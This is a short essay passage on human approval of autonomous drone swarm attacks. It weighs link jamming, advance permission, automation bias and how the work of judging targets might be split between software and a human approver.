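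Jamming is a harder objection to answer, because an enemy who can block the link can prevent any attack that needs approval. Those who insist on approval have to accept that some lawful targets will escape. They can reply that a force already accepts such losses when it holds fire because civilians are nearby, and that drones could still attack after losing the link if an operator had already approved that particular target. Broader advance permission would let the swarm attack more of the targets that would otherwise escape, but nobody could call the drones off if a minibus carrying civilians arrived.

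An exhausted approver may recognise a radar less reliably than software does, and automation bias may mean that human approval adds delay but little protection. But the approver must also judge whether destroying the radar is still worth the risk to the people beside it, and software that is better at telling radars from lorries is not necessarily better at making that judgement. A sensible arrangement could let the software reject weak matches and leave the person to consider the surroundings and the value of the attack. How much protection this gives would depend on how many bad requests the person refused.
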